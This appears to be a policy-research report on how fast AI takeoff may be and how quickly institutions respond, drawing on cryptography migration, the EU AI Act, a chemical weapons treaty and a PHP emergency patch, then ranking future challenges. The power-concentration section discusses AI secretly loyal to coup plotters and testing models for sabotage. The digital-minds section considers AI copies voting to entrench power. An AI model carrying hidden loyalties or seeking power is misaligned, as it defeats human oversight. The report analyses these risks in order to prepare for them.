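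Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" a more serious threshold, which requires AI to have roughly doubled the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

Regular reporting could shorten these delays. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. If outsiders could check these figures every month, governments might learn of an acceleration early. That could give them several more months to respond without slowing AI down.

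### What forecasters expect

Current forecasts differ more about dates than about whether AI can speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much, while Ord's range for transformative AI spans many decades. These are different milestones, so part of the gap comes from the extra time AI might need to go from automating research to transforming science.

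Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR's assessment persuaded many people to expect AI sooner. He puts progress several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or companies could decide to stop.

A forecast of when AI will automate research doesn't determine how long takeoff will last afterwards. Two people could both expect full automation in 2028, but one could expect software to improve a thousandfold within 16 months while the other expected that to take five years. In the table of feedback loops, the only difference between these forecasts is that the first has an r of 3 and the second an r of 1. Someone preparing a treaty needs to know how long takeoff will last at least as much as when research will be automated.

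### Whether short timelines mean a fast takeoff

OpenAI argued in 2023 that an early start would make takeoff slower, because less spare computing power would have built up by then. MacAskill and Taylor expect the opposite, because they think developers will automate the quickest feedback loop first.

Which of these is right depends on why AI arrives late. If the computing power available for running AI keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 1,500 times greater in 2035 than in 2027. If a missing idea had been the only obstacle, and someone found it in 2035, a company could immediately run 1,500 times as many AI researchers as it could have in 2027. Takeoff might then be extremely fast, as OpenAI feared. But if AI was late because each AI researcher needed 1,500 times as much computing power, the company could run no more of them than if AI had arrived in 2027.

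Evidence from 2026 weakens OpenAI's argument for the early case. For example, 100,000 chips each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would complete 10^26 operations in about a month. If most new Claude models need less than that, a large developer can train one and still have most of the year's computing power left for experiments and for running AI researchers. Much of that capacity now serves customers, but a company that thought it was close to an intelligence explosion could divert it to research. An early takeoff could therefore be fast even with far fewer chips than the world will have in 2035.

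The argument about feedback loops seems stronger on present evidence, since software has contributed most of the recent progress and AI already appears to be speeding up software work at one leading company. But the argument supports only a tendency. Long timelines would be reassuring if they came from expensive AI and disappointing returns to research. They would be much less reassuring if a ban or a missing idea had held AI back while chips accumulated. People who had spent those years planning for a slow takeoff might then have only months to respond.

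## How quickly institutions act, with and without preparation

How much people could do in those months depends on what they had finished beforehand. In 2026, AI uncovered a danger that governments had spent ten years preparing for, almost by accident. Other cases with known dates went less smoothly.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key and prove their identities. It relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, though a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody had built such a machine when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for replacements in 2016. NIST and outside cryptographers assessed 82 algorithms from 25 countries (NIST 2024). The agency chose four in 2022, published drafts of three standards in 2023 and finished them in August 2024,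 about eight years after the call.

Cryptography faced a different danger before the quantum computer arrived. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. A replacement already existed because NIST's new standards rely on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses.

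If NIST had started only then and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in about 2034. It would surely have worked faster in an emergency, so the early start probably saved less than eight years. But cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and that testing is hard to rush.

There was some luck in this too. In the same week, Anthropic published separate results that weaken the mathematics behind two of the three new standards. *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), by the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, explains that these attacks need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic also sees no practical break but is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over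 the long run. NIST had allowed for such a surprise by basing its third standard, a backup for digital signatures, on a different approach.

### From a standard to a working system

A cryptographic standard protects nobody until engineers install it. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) reports that full installation has historically taken 10 to 20 years. Engineers must update communication protocols, software libraries and the systems that issue digital certificates before many applications can switch. They must also upgrade or redesign some security hardware, because post-quantum keys are often larger.

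Companies can begin before the standard is final. Cloudflare started preparing in 2019 and turned on the new encryption for all the websites it serves in 2022, two years before NIST finished the standard (Cloudflare, 2026). But visitors' browsers must support it too. The new encryption covered just over half of human traffic to the company by late October 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025), about 65% by April 2026 and 73% by December. The share grew by almost three percentage points a month at first and then by about one. At the slower rate, the remaining 27 points would take more than two years.

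Even that 73% of connections is only partly protected. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) notes that those connections still use the old kind of certificate to prove a website's identity. Someone able to forge such a certificate could impersonate a bank, even over a well-encrypted connection.

In April, Cloudflare planned to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography in 2029. Its researcher Westerbaan said the switch would take "years, not months" because systems depend on one another and on outside suppliers (ADMIN, *Cloudflare Resets Post-Quantum Roadmap to 2029*, 2026). By December, Cloudflare (2026) had moved the deadline to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switches from several years away to the first half of 2027.

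Federal agencies have longer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an order President Trump signed in June gives them until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and another year for digital signatures. The previous target was 2035. These are all still plans, and the companies with the earliest dates have skilled engineers and control most of their own systems. In December, the National Security Agency advised organisations to list the algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment that can't be updated.

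Switching to new encryption methods is already too late to protect some secrets, because spies can store encrypted messages today and read them once they learn to break the old methods. People whose connections switched in 2022 have protected four years of messages that a later switch can't protect.

### A law whose deadlines moved

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and national governments agreed on a text in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, were due to apply in August 2026. But an amendment postponed them to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

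OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and lawmakers had to work out rules for general-purpose models while still negotiating the rest of the law. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, well before the high-risk duties in the original proposal. The general-purpose rules directly affect fairly few developers, whereas the high-risk duties apply to companies across the economy and depend on detailed technical standards, which were late.

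An early start therefore helped less than it did in cryptography. The EU had a legal framework and could add rules for new models to it, but it had not finished the standards specifying what companies had to do, so they could hardly prepare.

### A treaty that took 17 years

Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, but many kept stockpiles. In 1980, the disarmament forum in Geneva set up a working group on a treaty to eliminate the weapons. Inspections were one of the hardest subjects, and the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections only in 1987. Negotiators completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and countries began signing it in January 1993.

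The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect only 180 days after 65 countries had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, so the treaty entered into force in April 1997, four days after the United States ratified it. Destroying the weapons took far longer because countries had to build special plants to do it safely. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

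In a one-year takeoff, the 180-day wait alone would take up half the time. Diplomats could write a shorter wait into a new treaty, but each country would still need time to decide whether to join. They could also agree in advance to apply a treaty provisionally from the day it is signed, which would help only if the governments concerned were already willing to sign.

### An emergency repair

People can respond within days when they need only a small piece of software and there is already a way to distribute it. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers found several flaws in PHP in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them at the time. In 2026, a security team called Calif used AI to help develop working attacks and warned the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language.

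News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the emergency release. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Administrators around the world rushed to install the fixes. Within days, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass break-ins, as the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* indicates.

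It's hard to know how much damage the rush prevented. Irei raises the possibility that the industry overreacted, and attackers may have been less capable than people feared. Many servers also run outdated versions of PHP, so releasing a fix doesn't mean everyone has it.

The emergency was partly avoidable. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem since 2024. Leaving it alone made some sense while nobody could exploit it, but became unsafe once AI made attackers more capable. Maintainers of other software may have similar lists of flaws they once considered harmless, and they have little time to check them. In August, eight weeks before the PHP fixes came out, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic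 issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

### Comparing the cases with takeoff

The table compares these lead times with takeoffs lasting one and eight years, assuming people start when takeoff begins and work no faster than before.

| Response | Period | Time taken | Ready in a one-year takeoff? | Ready in an eight-year takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing new cryptographic standards | 2016 to August 2024 | About 8 years | No | Barely |
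| Switching key agreement in important federal systems | August 2024 to end of 2030 (planned) | 6.4 years | No | Yes, if the standards already exist |
| Applying the EU's main high-risk duties | April 2021 to December 2027 (planned) | 6.6 years | No | Yes |
| Bringing the chemical weapons treaty into force | 1980 to April 1997 | 17 years | No | No |
| Releasing the PHP fixes after the first attempted attack | 17 to 21 October 2026 | 4 days | Yes | Yes |

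The four days don't include all the work on PHP, because Calif had warned the maintainers well before the first attack. For cryptography, the total time is the sum of the first two rows. Governments starting from nothing would have chosen a standard by the end of an eight-year takeoff, but would still have most of the installation left to do.

We can't infer from a handful of cases how long institutions usually take, especially when we choose the cases after seeing how they turned out. Including proposals that governments never adopted, which have no completion date, would make institutions look slower. Including the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, would make them look faster. Formal negotiations on the treaty began in December 1986 and finished nine months later, and it entered into force in January 1989. Its negotiators could build on a framework that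 countries had agreed in 1985, so this is also a case of preparation.

None of the older cases took place during a rapid takeoff, when people might try much harder. The amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force, because lawmakers had to finish before the original deadline, but it is easier to delay a legal duty than to design one. Urgency could also make agreement harder if rivals thought a few more months of AI progress would strengthen their position.

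### Which steps AI can shorten

AI could speed up some of this work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature method that NIST was still evaluating. The model finished the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Such a flaw is much easier to fix during the evaluation than after millions of devices have adopted the method. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to learn to attack cryptography, because the world was already choosing replacements.

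Checking the results can take longer than producing them. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A subtler result, such as one that makes an impractical attack somewhat faster, is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but people often still have to make sure the proof addresses the right question.

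| Case | Mostly cognitive steps | Steps that depend on people or physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Designing and attacking methods; finding old algorithms in software; rewriting code | Agreeing on one standard; earning trust; coordinating suppliers; replacing hardware |
| AI Act | Comparing drafts; predicting effects; writing technical standards | Bargaining between Parliament and governments; voting; giving companies notice |
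| Chemical weapons | Drafting the text; designing inspections | Trusting rivals; ratifying; building plants and destroying stockpiles |
| PHP | Finding flaws; writing and testing fixes | Keeping the flaws secret; persuading administrators to install the fixes |

Some of these steps involve both kinds of work. For example, even if AI brokered a compromise, each government would still have to accept it.

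The lead-time model gives a rough estimate of how much human time would have to be cut for a process to fit into one year. Suppose that AI does all the cognitive work ten times faster. An eight-year standards process would fit only if human steps took no more than about 11 weeks (0.22 years), since 0.22 + (7.78 ÷ 10) ≈ 1. The AI Act, which took about 3.3 years from proposal to entry into force, would fit only if human steps took at most nine months.

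A treaty that would normally take 17 years couldn't be completed in a one-year takeoff, because even if all the work were cognitive and went ten times faster, it would take 1.7 years. It could be completed in an eight-year takeoff if the steps that people must do themselves took no more than seven years. Countries took about four and a half years to bring the chemical weapons treaty into force after its text was ready. At that pace, about two and a half years would be left for bargaining and building trust.

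Even if AI did the cognitive work a hundred times faster instead of ten, the standards process could include only about 48 weeks of human time and still finish within a year. That is over four times as much as with a tenfold speed-up, but still a small part of eight years. Redirecting more AI labour to the problem has the same limit, so people who want a standard within a year have to remove some of the human steps or complete them in advance.

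### Whether governments can use AI's help

Officials also need to be able to use the AI. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argued that the US government was falling behind private companies and that the gap would probably grow, partly because the same delay leaves the government further behind when AI improves faster.

A year later, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found rapid growth alongside many of the same obstacles. Agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, but these numbers are hard to compare because agencies count their uses inconsistently and the government clarified its reporting rules in between. Five large agencies accounted for more than half the total. Of the projects whose stage was reported, nearly 60% were still being tested or hadn't yet been deployed.

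Rules designed for slower technologies cause much of the delay. Agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the financial year starts. An agency that requested money for AI on the first day of a one-year takeoff might receive it six months after the takeoff ended. Security approvals cover a system as it was when assessed, and a major change usually requires another assessment. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new service can wait six to nine months for permission.

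Agencies can get some funding faster through the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for projects outside the usual budget cycle. But they find its applications difficult, and its authority to spend recently lapsed for two months. The government is also trying to simplify security approval for cloud services. Making such changes before takeoff would be especially valuable if takeoff is fast, because rewriting the rules during it would itself take time.

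Agencies also lack staff who understand AI. Fewer than 3% of their technical job advertisements since 2016 have mentioned AI skills. A hiring drive raised the share to about 8% in 2024, but many of the new experts may still have been on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the government cut its workforce in 2025. Brookings couldn't establish how many left. The government offers AI training, but employees have little incentive to take time from their other work for it.

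Access to the best models can also depend on politics. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after disputes about surveillance, the use of AI in war and the company's supposed political bias, the first time it had done this to an American company. An agency that relied on a single supplier could lose its AI help in the middle of a crisis, so having at least two approved suppliers beforehand would be safer.

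Keeping a dangerous discovery secret makes it harder for attackers to copy, but it also means that most organisations must decide how much to spend on a threat they can't examine. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that the company had been briefed on a serious problem but couldn't yet give all the details. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using either of the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography. Organisations without the details can act quickly only if they trust the people who have seen the evidence.

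Adopting AI faster would not always help. More than 85% of the high-impact AI systems that agencies had deployed by 2025 lacked some of the required information on risk management. The government's auditors also found that its guidance on AI didn't fully address privacy. If a crisis forced agencies to adopt much stronger systems within weeks, they would have even less time to check them.

Forethought therefore wants agencies to adopt AI steadily, with safeguards, before such a crisis. It also recommends preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice. A commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap* thought the paper should have said more about the dangers of adoption, including government dependence on AI. Officials who rely on AI every day might find it harder to restrict the companies that supply it. Forethought acknowledges that adoption could weaken oversight.

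Such teams could avoid some of the dependence, because agencies would not have to use AI widely in the meantime. But the teams would still need security clearances, contracts and access to government data, which people have to approve. A team that applied only after takeoff began might spend much of a one-year window waiting.

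## Which challenges gain most from early work

Slow institutions do the most harm when a challenge arrives before AI can help with it. Nobody can say when most of the challenges will arrive, but their requirements suggest a rough order. A coup may need little more than capable software and a few people who control it, while a drone army needs factories and a race for the asteroids needs spacecraft. A software-driven takeoff would therefore bring coups forward more than it would asteroid mining.

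### Concentration of power

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order or change sides. In Forethought's 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI loyal to one leader could replace these people, leaving nobody who could refuse. People plotting to seize power might already hold office, or they might work for the company that builds the army's AI and hide instructions in it.

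AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to run a police force or a ministry, so an AI-enabled coup could become possible partway through takeoff. In a slow takeoff, courts, legislatures and rival companies would probably have similar AI by then. In a fast takeoff, a single company might be months ahead of everyone else, and the plotters could control the systems that defenders needed.

Taylor's coup estimates in Forethought's 2026 note apply only if the United States gains a decisive lead and AI does not take over. The table combines them with her estimates of who gains such a lead, for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

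| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US gains a decisive lead | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Risk of a coup there if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| **Risk from US coups, in percentage points** | **19** | **5.5** | **2.5** |
| Chance that China gains a decisive lead | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Risk of extreme concentration of power if it does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Risk from a Chinese lead, in percentage points** | **5** | **15** | **25** |

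A safeguard that halved the risk of an American coup would remove about nine percentage points in the 2027 scenario and about one in the 2045 scenario. MacAskill's estimates for the United States vary less, from 10% to 20% depending on the year, so the difference would be smaller using his figures.

Taylor credits slower takeoff with only part of the drop from 22% to 7%. Even if that part were a third, a faster takeoff would add five percentage points, which is a large increase for a harm that people may never be able to undo.

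AI can draft laws and search other AI systems for hidden loyalties, but it can't bring an election forward, and outside testers still need a company's permission to examine its models. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes an independent organisation that would check models for sabotage and secret instructions. It also suggests that AI researchers agree to join a government project only if its systems verifiably refuse to help with blatant power grabs. Early work on these projects would produce testers who already have access and experience, and a group of researchers ready to act together.

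Decisions about where to build data centres and chip factories also last for years. Forethought's 2025 paper recommends spreading them across democratic countries, so that no single government controls them all. Proposing this during a one-year takeoff would be too late.

### Engineered pandemics

AI could give many more people the knowledge to make a dangerous pathogen, and cheaper gene synthesis makes the physical work easier. Forethought warns that without substantial preparation, a single release could kill most people on Earth. It recommends stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new pathogens, and installing far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light disables germs in indoor air.

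AI might design a better respirator in a day, but factories would still need time to make millions of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs 20 million respirators and can make a million a month. In a fast takeoff, AI that can help create a pandemic might appear after three months. Even if production began on the first day of takeoff, the country wouldn't have a full stockpile until 17 months after the danger appeared. Starting production a year before takeoff would cut this to five months.

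In a slow takeoff, the same danger might take two years to appear. A government that began producing respirators when takeoff began would finish four months before the danger appeared, so starting earlier would make no difference. But many governments would wait until they could see the danger. The gap would then be 20 months at either speed, and a year of production before takeoff would cut it to eight months. Early stockpiling is therefore a good investment for anyone who expects a fast takeoff or doubts that governments will act on a warning.

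Longer timelines give dangerous knowledge more time to spread. Taylor expects them to bring better policies and defences, but also more years in which more people could use that knowledge to make a weapon.

Pandemics and wars threaten much less of the future's value than concentration of power does, according to the estimates in Forethought's 2026 note. For 2027, Taylor puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 24% and the risk of other catastrophes at 3%. MacAskill attributes half of the expected loss from other catastrophes to extinction, and the rest to civilisation having to rebuild or taking a worse course. On this measure, a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people without changing humanity's long-term prospects would barely count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should give biodefence far more weight.

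### Autonomous weapons and war

One insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth could fit in a large aircraft hangar, according to Forethought's 2025 paper. Building such a swarm currently costs much less than defending against it. Because drones require manufacturing, this danger will probably arrive later in a software-driven takeoff than AI-designed pathogens. AI might help engineers design defences by then, but countries would still have to manufacture and install them.

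Early limits on drone armies are valuable because small weapons are easy to hide. Before countries have built drone armies, inspectors can watch a fairly small number of factories. Afterwards, each country would have to trust that its rival hadn't kept a hangar full of drones, and might refuse to give up its own. An early agreement would also establish inspection methods and a shared idea of what counts as a violation.

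The effect of takeoff speed on war is less clear. Taylor suggests that in a very sudden takeoff, one power might gain a decisive lead before its rival realised it had reason to attack. In a very slow one, diplomats would have time to negotiate treaties. The danger may be greatest in between, when governments can see they are losing the race but haven't agreed on what to do about it. Early diplomacy might therefore be more valuable if takeoff lasts two or three years than if it lasts two or three weeks.

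### Public reasoning

People already spend about ten billion dollars a year on propaganda, by Forethought's estimate, and AI makes it cheap to write a different argument for every reader. AI can also help people reason. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. AI tools that help people reason are arriving at the same time as AI propaganda, but people may take years to trust them.

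If people discover that AI can argue persuasively for anything, they may stop listening to arguments altogether. They could then see an honest fact-checking tool that appeared during a crisis as another attempt to manipulate them.

People could come to trust AI forecasts if they prove accurate, but this takes time. People need to see the results of roughly 100 predictions to tell a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time. AI could make those predictions within minutes, but if they concern events a year away, the results would still take a year. Predictions about next week would give quicker results, but weaker evidence of how well the AI predicts more distant events.

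Forethought's list of projects includes public forecasts and a service that would score politicians and pundits on their past claims. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from those people behaving differently because they know anyone could look up their record. This only works if many people use the service before the crisis begins.

In a fast takeoff, programmers could rebuild today's software within days, so the code would lose its value faster than an archive of old predictions or a reputation for fairness. But a record earned with a 2027 model is weak evidence about the model that replaces it in 2029. The public would have to trust the organisation that tests each new model, which is a good reason to found one early. Many people may still reject any fact-checker that contradicts their side, so early work on fact-checkers is less certain to help than stockpiling respirators.

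### Digital minds

Companies could create vast numbers of AI systems before anyone knows whether those systems can suffer. Later AI might make great progress on the philosophy and still judge this question poorly. Forethought points out that companies have a commercial reason to make AI companions act as if they have feelings. Companies also have a reason to train systems to enjoy serving people or to deny being sentient. An AI system's statements about its own welfare may therefore reflect its training, and people could reasonably doubt its advice about the welfare of other AI systems.

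A slow takeoff would give philosophers more time to work out whether AI systems should have rights, but it would also give businesses more time to become dependent on systems without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with factory farming, in which people breed chickens to grow as fast as possible. In a fast takeoff, one company could create as many systems within months and settle the question of rights by default. Takeoff speed may therefore matter less than whether anyone sets rules before large industries depend on systems without rights.

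Some rules are much easier to reverse than others. If every copy of an AI system could vote, a system that doubled its copies daily would outnumber humanity after 33 days. Its copies could then vote against any attempt to take away their right to vote. Permission to refuse a distressing task would be far easier to withdraw if people later decided that the system feels nothing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest minimum standards, such as that sentient systems should be able to state their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and ask to leave their circumstances. Companies could adopt such standards without agreeing on which systems are conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't want AI to have as many rights as possible, because some rights would make it easier for AI to take power. Early work should therefore aim for provisional protections with a review date, and leave voting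 rights for later.

### Space resources

Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, so a country that built self-replicating industry in space first could end up far richer than all the others without fighting anyone. Such industry needs advanced robots and cheap launches, so the race for it probably won't begin until AI is already helping governments, but governments are writing some of the rules for space now.

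In 2025, Forethought expected major new space agreements by around 2027 and noted talk of a new treaty. *UNISPACE IV Non Paper*, from the UN's space office (UNOOSA), also called 2027 "a pivotal year" because work on space resources, lunar activities and long-term sustainability would come together then.

By late 2026, governments had made progress towards principles on space resources that, unlike a treaty, wouldn't be binding. At the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* in April, Steven Freeland, who chairs the working group on space resources, told delegates that the group was working towards consensus on the principles by 2027. According to Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, Freeland chose between or merged many of the earlier alternatives in his draft for September. The group planned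 six meetings between September and the subcommittee's next session in April 2027. Ünüvar thinks the principles may become the foundations of international law on space resources.

The parent committee had a worse year. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that 84 countries met in June but couldn't agree to hold a space summit in 2027, or even adopt a report on their own meeting, so they left without an agreed agenda for the following year. Any of the committee's 110 members can block a decision. Delegates argued over whether documents should use the term "developing countries", and a shortage of UN money had cut the meeting by a day. In a United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair proposes settling the summit's details between sessions by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects, and then sending the result to the General Assembly.

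Forethought was right that 2027 would matter for space rules, but a major binding agreement by then looks unlikely. The working group has a five-year plan to write non-binding principles. The subcommittee meets once a year, so it would hold only one session during a one-year takeoff. A faster takeoff makes it more likely that the only rules in place when the race starts will be those that governments agree on in the next few years. Clear rules could help other countries justify stopping a resource grab while they still had the power to do so.

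### Agreeing to decide later

Forethought's list of projects suggests a moratorium on interstellar travel until people know how to govern other star systems, or until a fixed date such as 2100. This would let countries put off deciding how to divide the galaxy, and the agreement would be much shorter than a plan for dividing it.

Delaying missions to other galaxies by ten years would make little difference. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light would take about 30 billion years to get to most of the reachable galaxies, so the delay would add about one part in three billion to the journey time. Forethought's 2025 paper suggests that a new treaty could require broad international consent for such missions, and that governments might accept this easily because hardly anyone is thinking about the subject yet. They would have much more reason to object once one of them was nearly ready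 to launch.

Enforcing the moratorium would be harder than drafting it. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to that speed would take, at perfect efficiency, about eight hours of the world's current energy use. No launch today uses nearly that much energy, but a large space industry could supply it easily. Whoever reached a star first might be able to defend it against later arrivals, so a single secret launch could matter a great deal. Governments would need to inspect every payload going beyond Earth's orbit, and they could start building an inspection system now.

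Delay works well for space expansion because no one yet makes money from other star systems. It works less well for digital minds, since companies would lose money by not creating them, and it does nothing to stop a terrorist with a pathogen.

Forethought is much less confident about working on space now than about the other projects on its list, because space may become important only late in an intelligence explosion. One exception is data centres in orbit, which could affect who leads in AI and might fall outside their home countries' AI rules. Space industry lobbyists apparently spend only tens of millions of dollars a year, so a small research institute could have unusual influence.

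### Jobs and income

Large job losses could arrive at about the same time as AI that can help governments plan for them. How quickly jobs disappear depends on how fast employers adopt AI as well as on how fast it improves. A software-driven takeoff could finish before most employers had reorganised their work, and a coup might then be a more immediate danger than mass unemployment.

Governments can prepare several responses without knowing which one they will need. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) offers policy ideas for further study, sorted by how severe and fast the disruption might be. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) arranges policies in tiers and discusses how to judge when to move to the next. In the most extreme case, AI would replace human labour in general, and the main problem would be sharing the gains from very rapid growth.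 Anthropic has a financial interest in how governments tax AI, but the tiers are useful whatever policies a government puts in them.

Brookings describes policies under discussion in the United States, ranging from more generous unemployment insurance to taxes on AI use and public funds that own shares in AI companies. Unemployment insurance is the easiest to expand because it already exists. But Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that the program's designers meant it to replace lost income temporarily, not to carry workers through a lasting change in the economy.

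Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, argues that policymakers don't need to know the scale or pace of job losses to act. One way to act is to pass a law that takes effect automatically when an agreed indicator crosses a threshold. Suppose Congress needs a year to create a new benefit and agencies need another six months to start paying it. If Congress started at the beginning of a one-year takeoff, the first payments would arrive six months after the takeoff ended. With the law and the payment system already in place, payments could begin within a month or two of the trigger.

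The historical case for automatic triggers is weaker than this suggests. Congress extended unemployment benefits case by case in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, and those extensions compare well with common proposals for triggers. Triggers designed to act at the start of a recession would have extended benefits in healthier job markets than Congress usually did. But Congress had months to respond in those recessions, and it might not in a fast takeoff.

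Choosing the indicator is also difficult. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so it could stay low even if AI replaced many workers who then stopped looking. A law that also tracked the share of adults in work, or workers' share of national income, would be less likely to miss these job losses.

A public fund has to buy its shares in AI companies before they grow. If the companies then grow tenfold, $10 billion of shares becomes worth $100 billion. A government could instead tax the companies later, unless their owners had become powerful enough to prevent it.

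### Technologies that can mostly wait

Nanotechnology, as MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term, would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. It could make medicines and computer chips, but also new weapons. Preference-shaping technology would let people change what they or others want. A religious believer might use it to make sure that they, and later their children, never doubt their faith.

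Both will probably arrive late in takeoff, so AI should be able to do far more research on them than people can before anyone needs rules for them. Ord's discount for work that AI will probably make redundant would then be steep. A faster takeoff would probably make it steeper, because AI capable of this research would arrive sooner. Forethought would still like a few people to become experts, since these technologies could affect other challenges. Synthetic biologists are already learning to engineer the molecular machinery of cells, which could lead to a form of nanotechnology. An expert who noticed this happening early could warn people working to reduce the risk from biological weapons.

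### Comparing the challenges

Safeguards against coups seem to gain the most from early work if takeoff is fast, because defenders may never get the AI help they need. Pandemic stockpiles come next, because factories need time to produce them however good the designs are. In the table, a dagger (†) marks this report's own judgement, and the other entries follow Forethought's arguments, which are also forecasts.

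| Challenge | Arrival compared with usable AI help | What AI can't speed up much | Effect of faster takeoff on the value of work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Before it; plotters may control the AI | Replacing officeholders; giving independent testers access† | Raises it strongly† |
| Engineered pandemics | Possibly before it | Making and distributing equipment† | Raises it strongly† |
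| Autonomous weapons | After AI-designed pathogens, possibly before good defences† | Agreeing on limits and inspections† | Raises it for limits on weapons; unclear for preventing war† |
| Public reasoning | At about the same time† | Earning trust | Raises it for reputations and records; lowers it for software† |
| Digital minds | Before AI advice that people can trust on the subject† | Changing laws and public attitudes† | Raises it slightly† |
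| Space resources | After it, but governments may set rules before | Reaching consensus among governments | Raises it for basic rules and agreements to delay; lowers it for detailed plans† |
| Jobs and income | At about the same time† | Passing laws; setting up payments† | Raises it for laws with automatic triggers† |
| Nanotechnology and preference-shaping | After it | Training a few experts† | Probably lowers it† |
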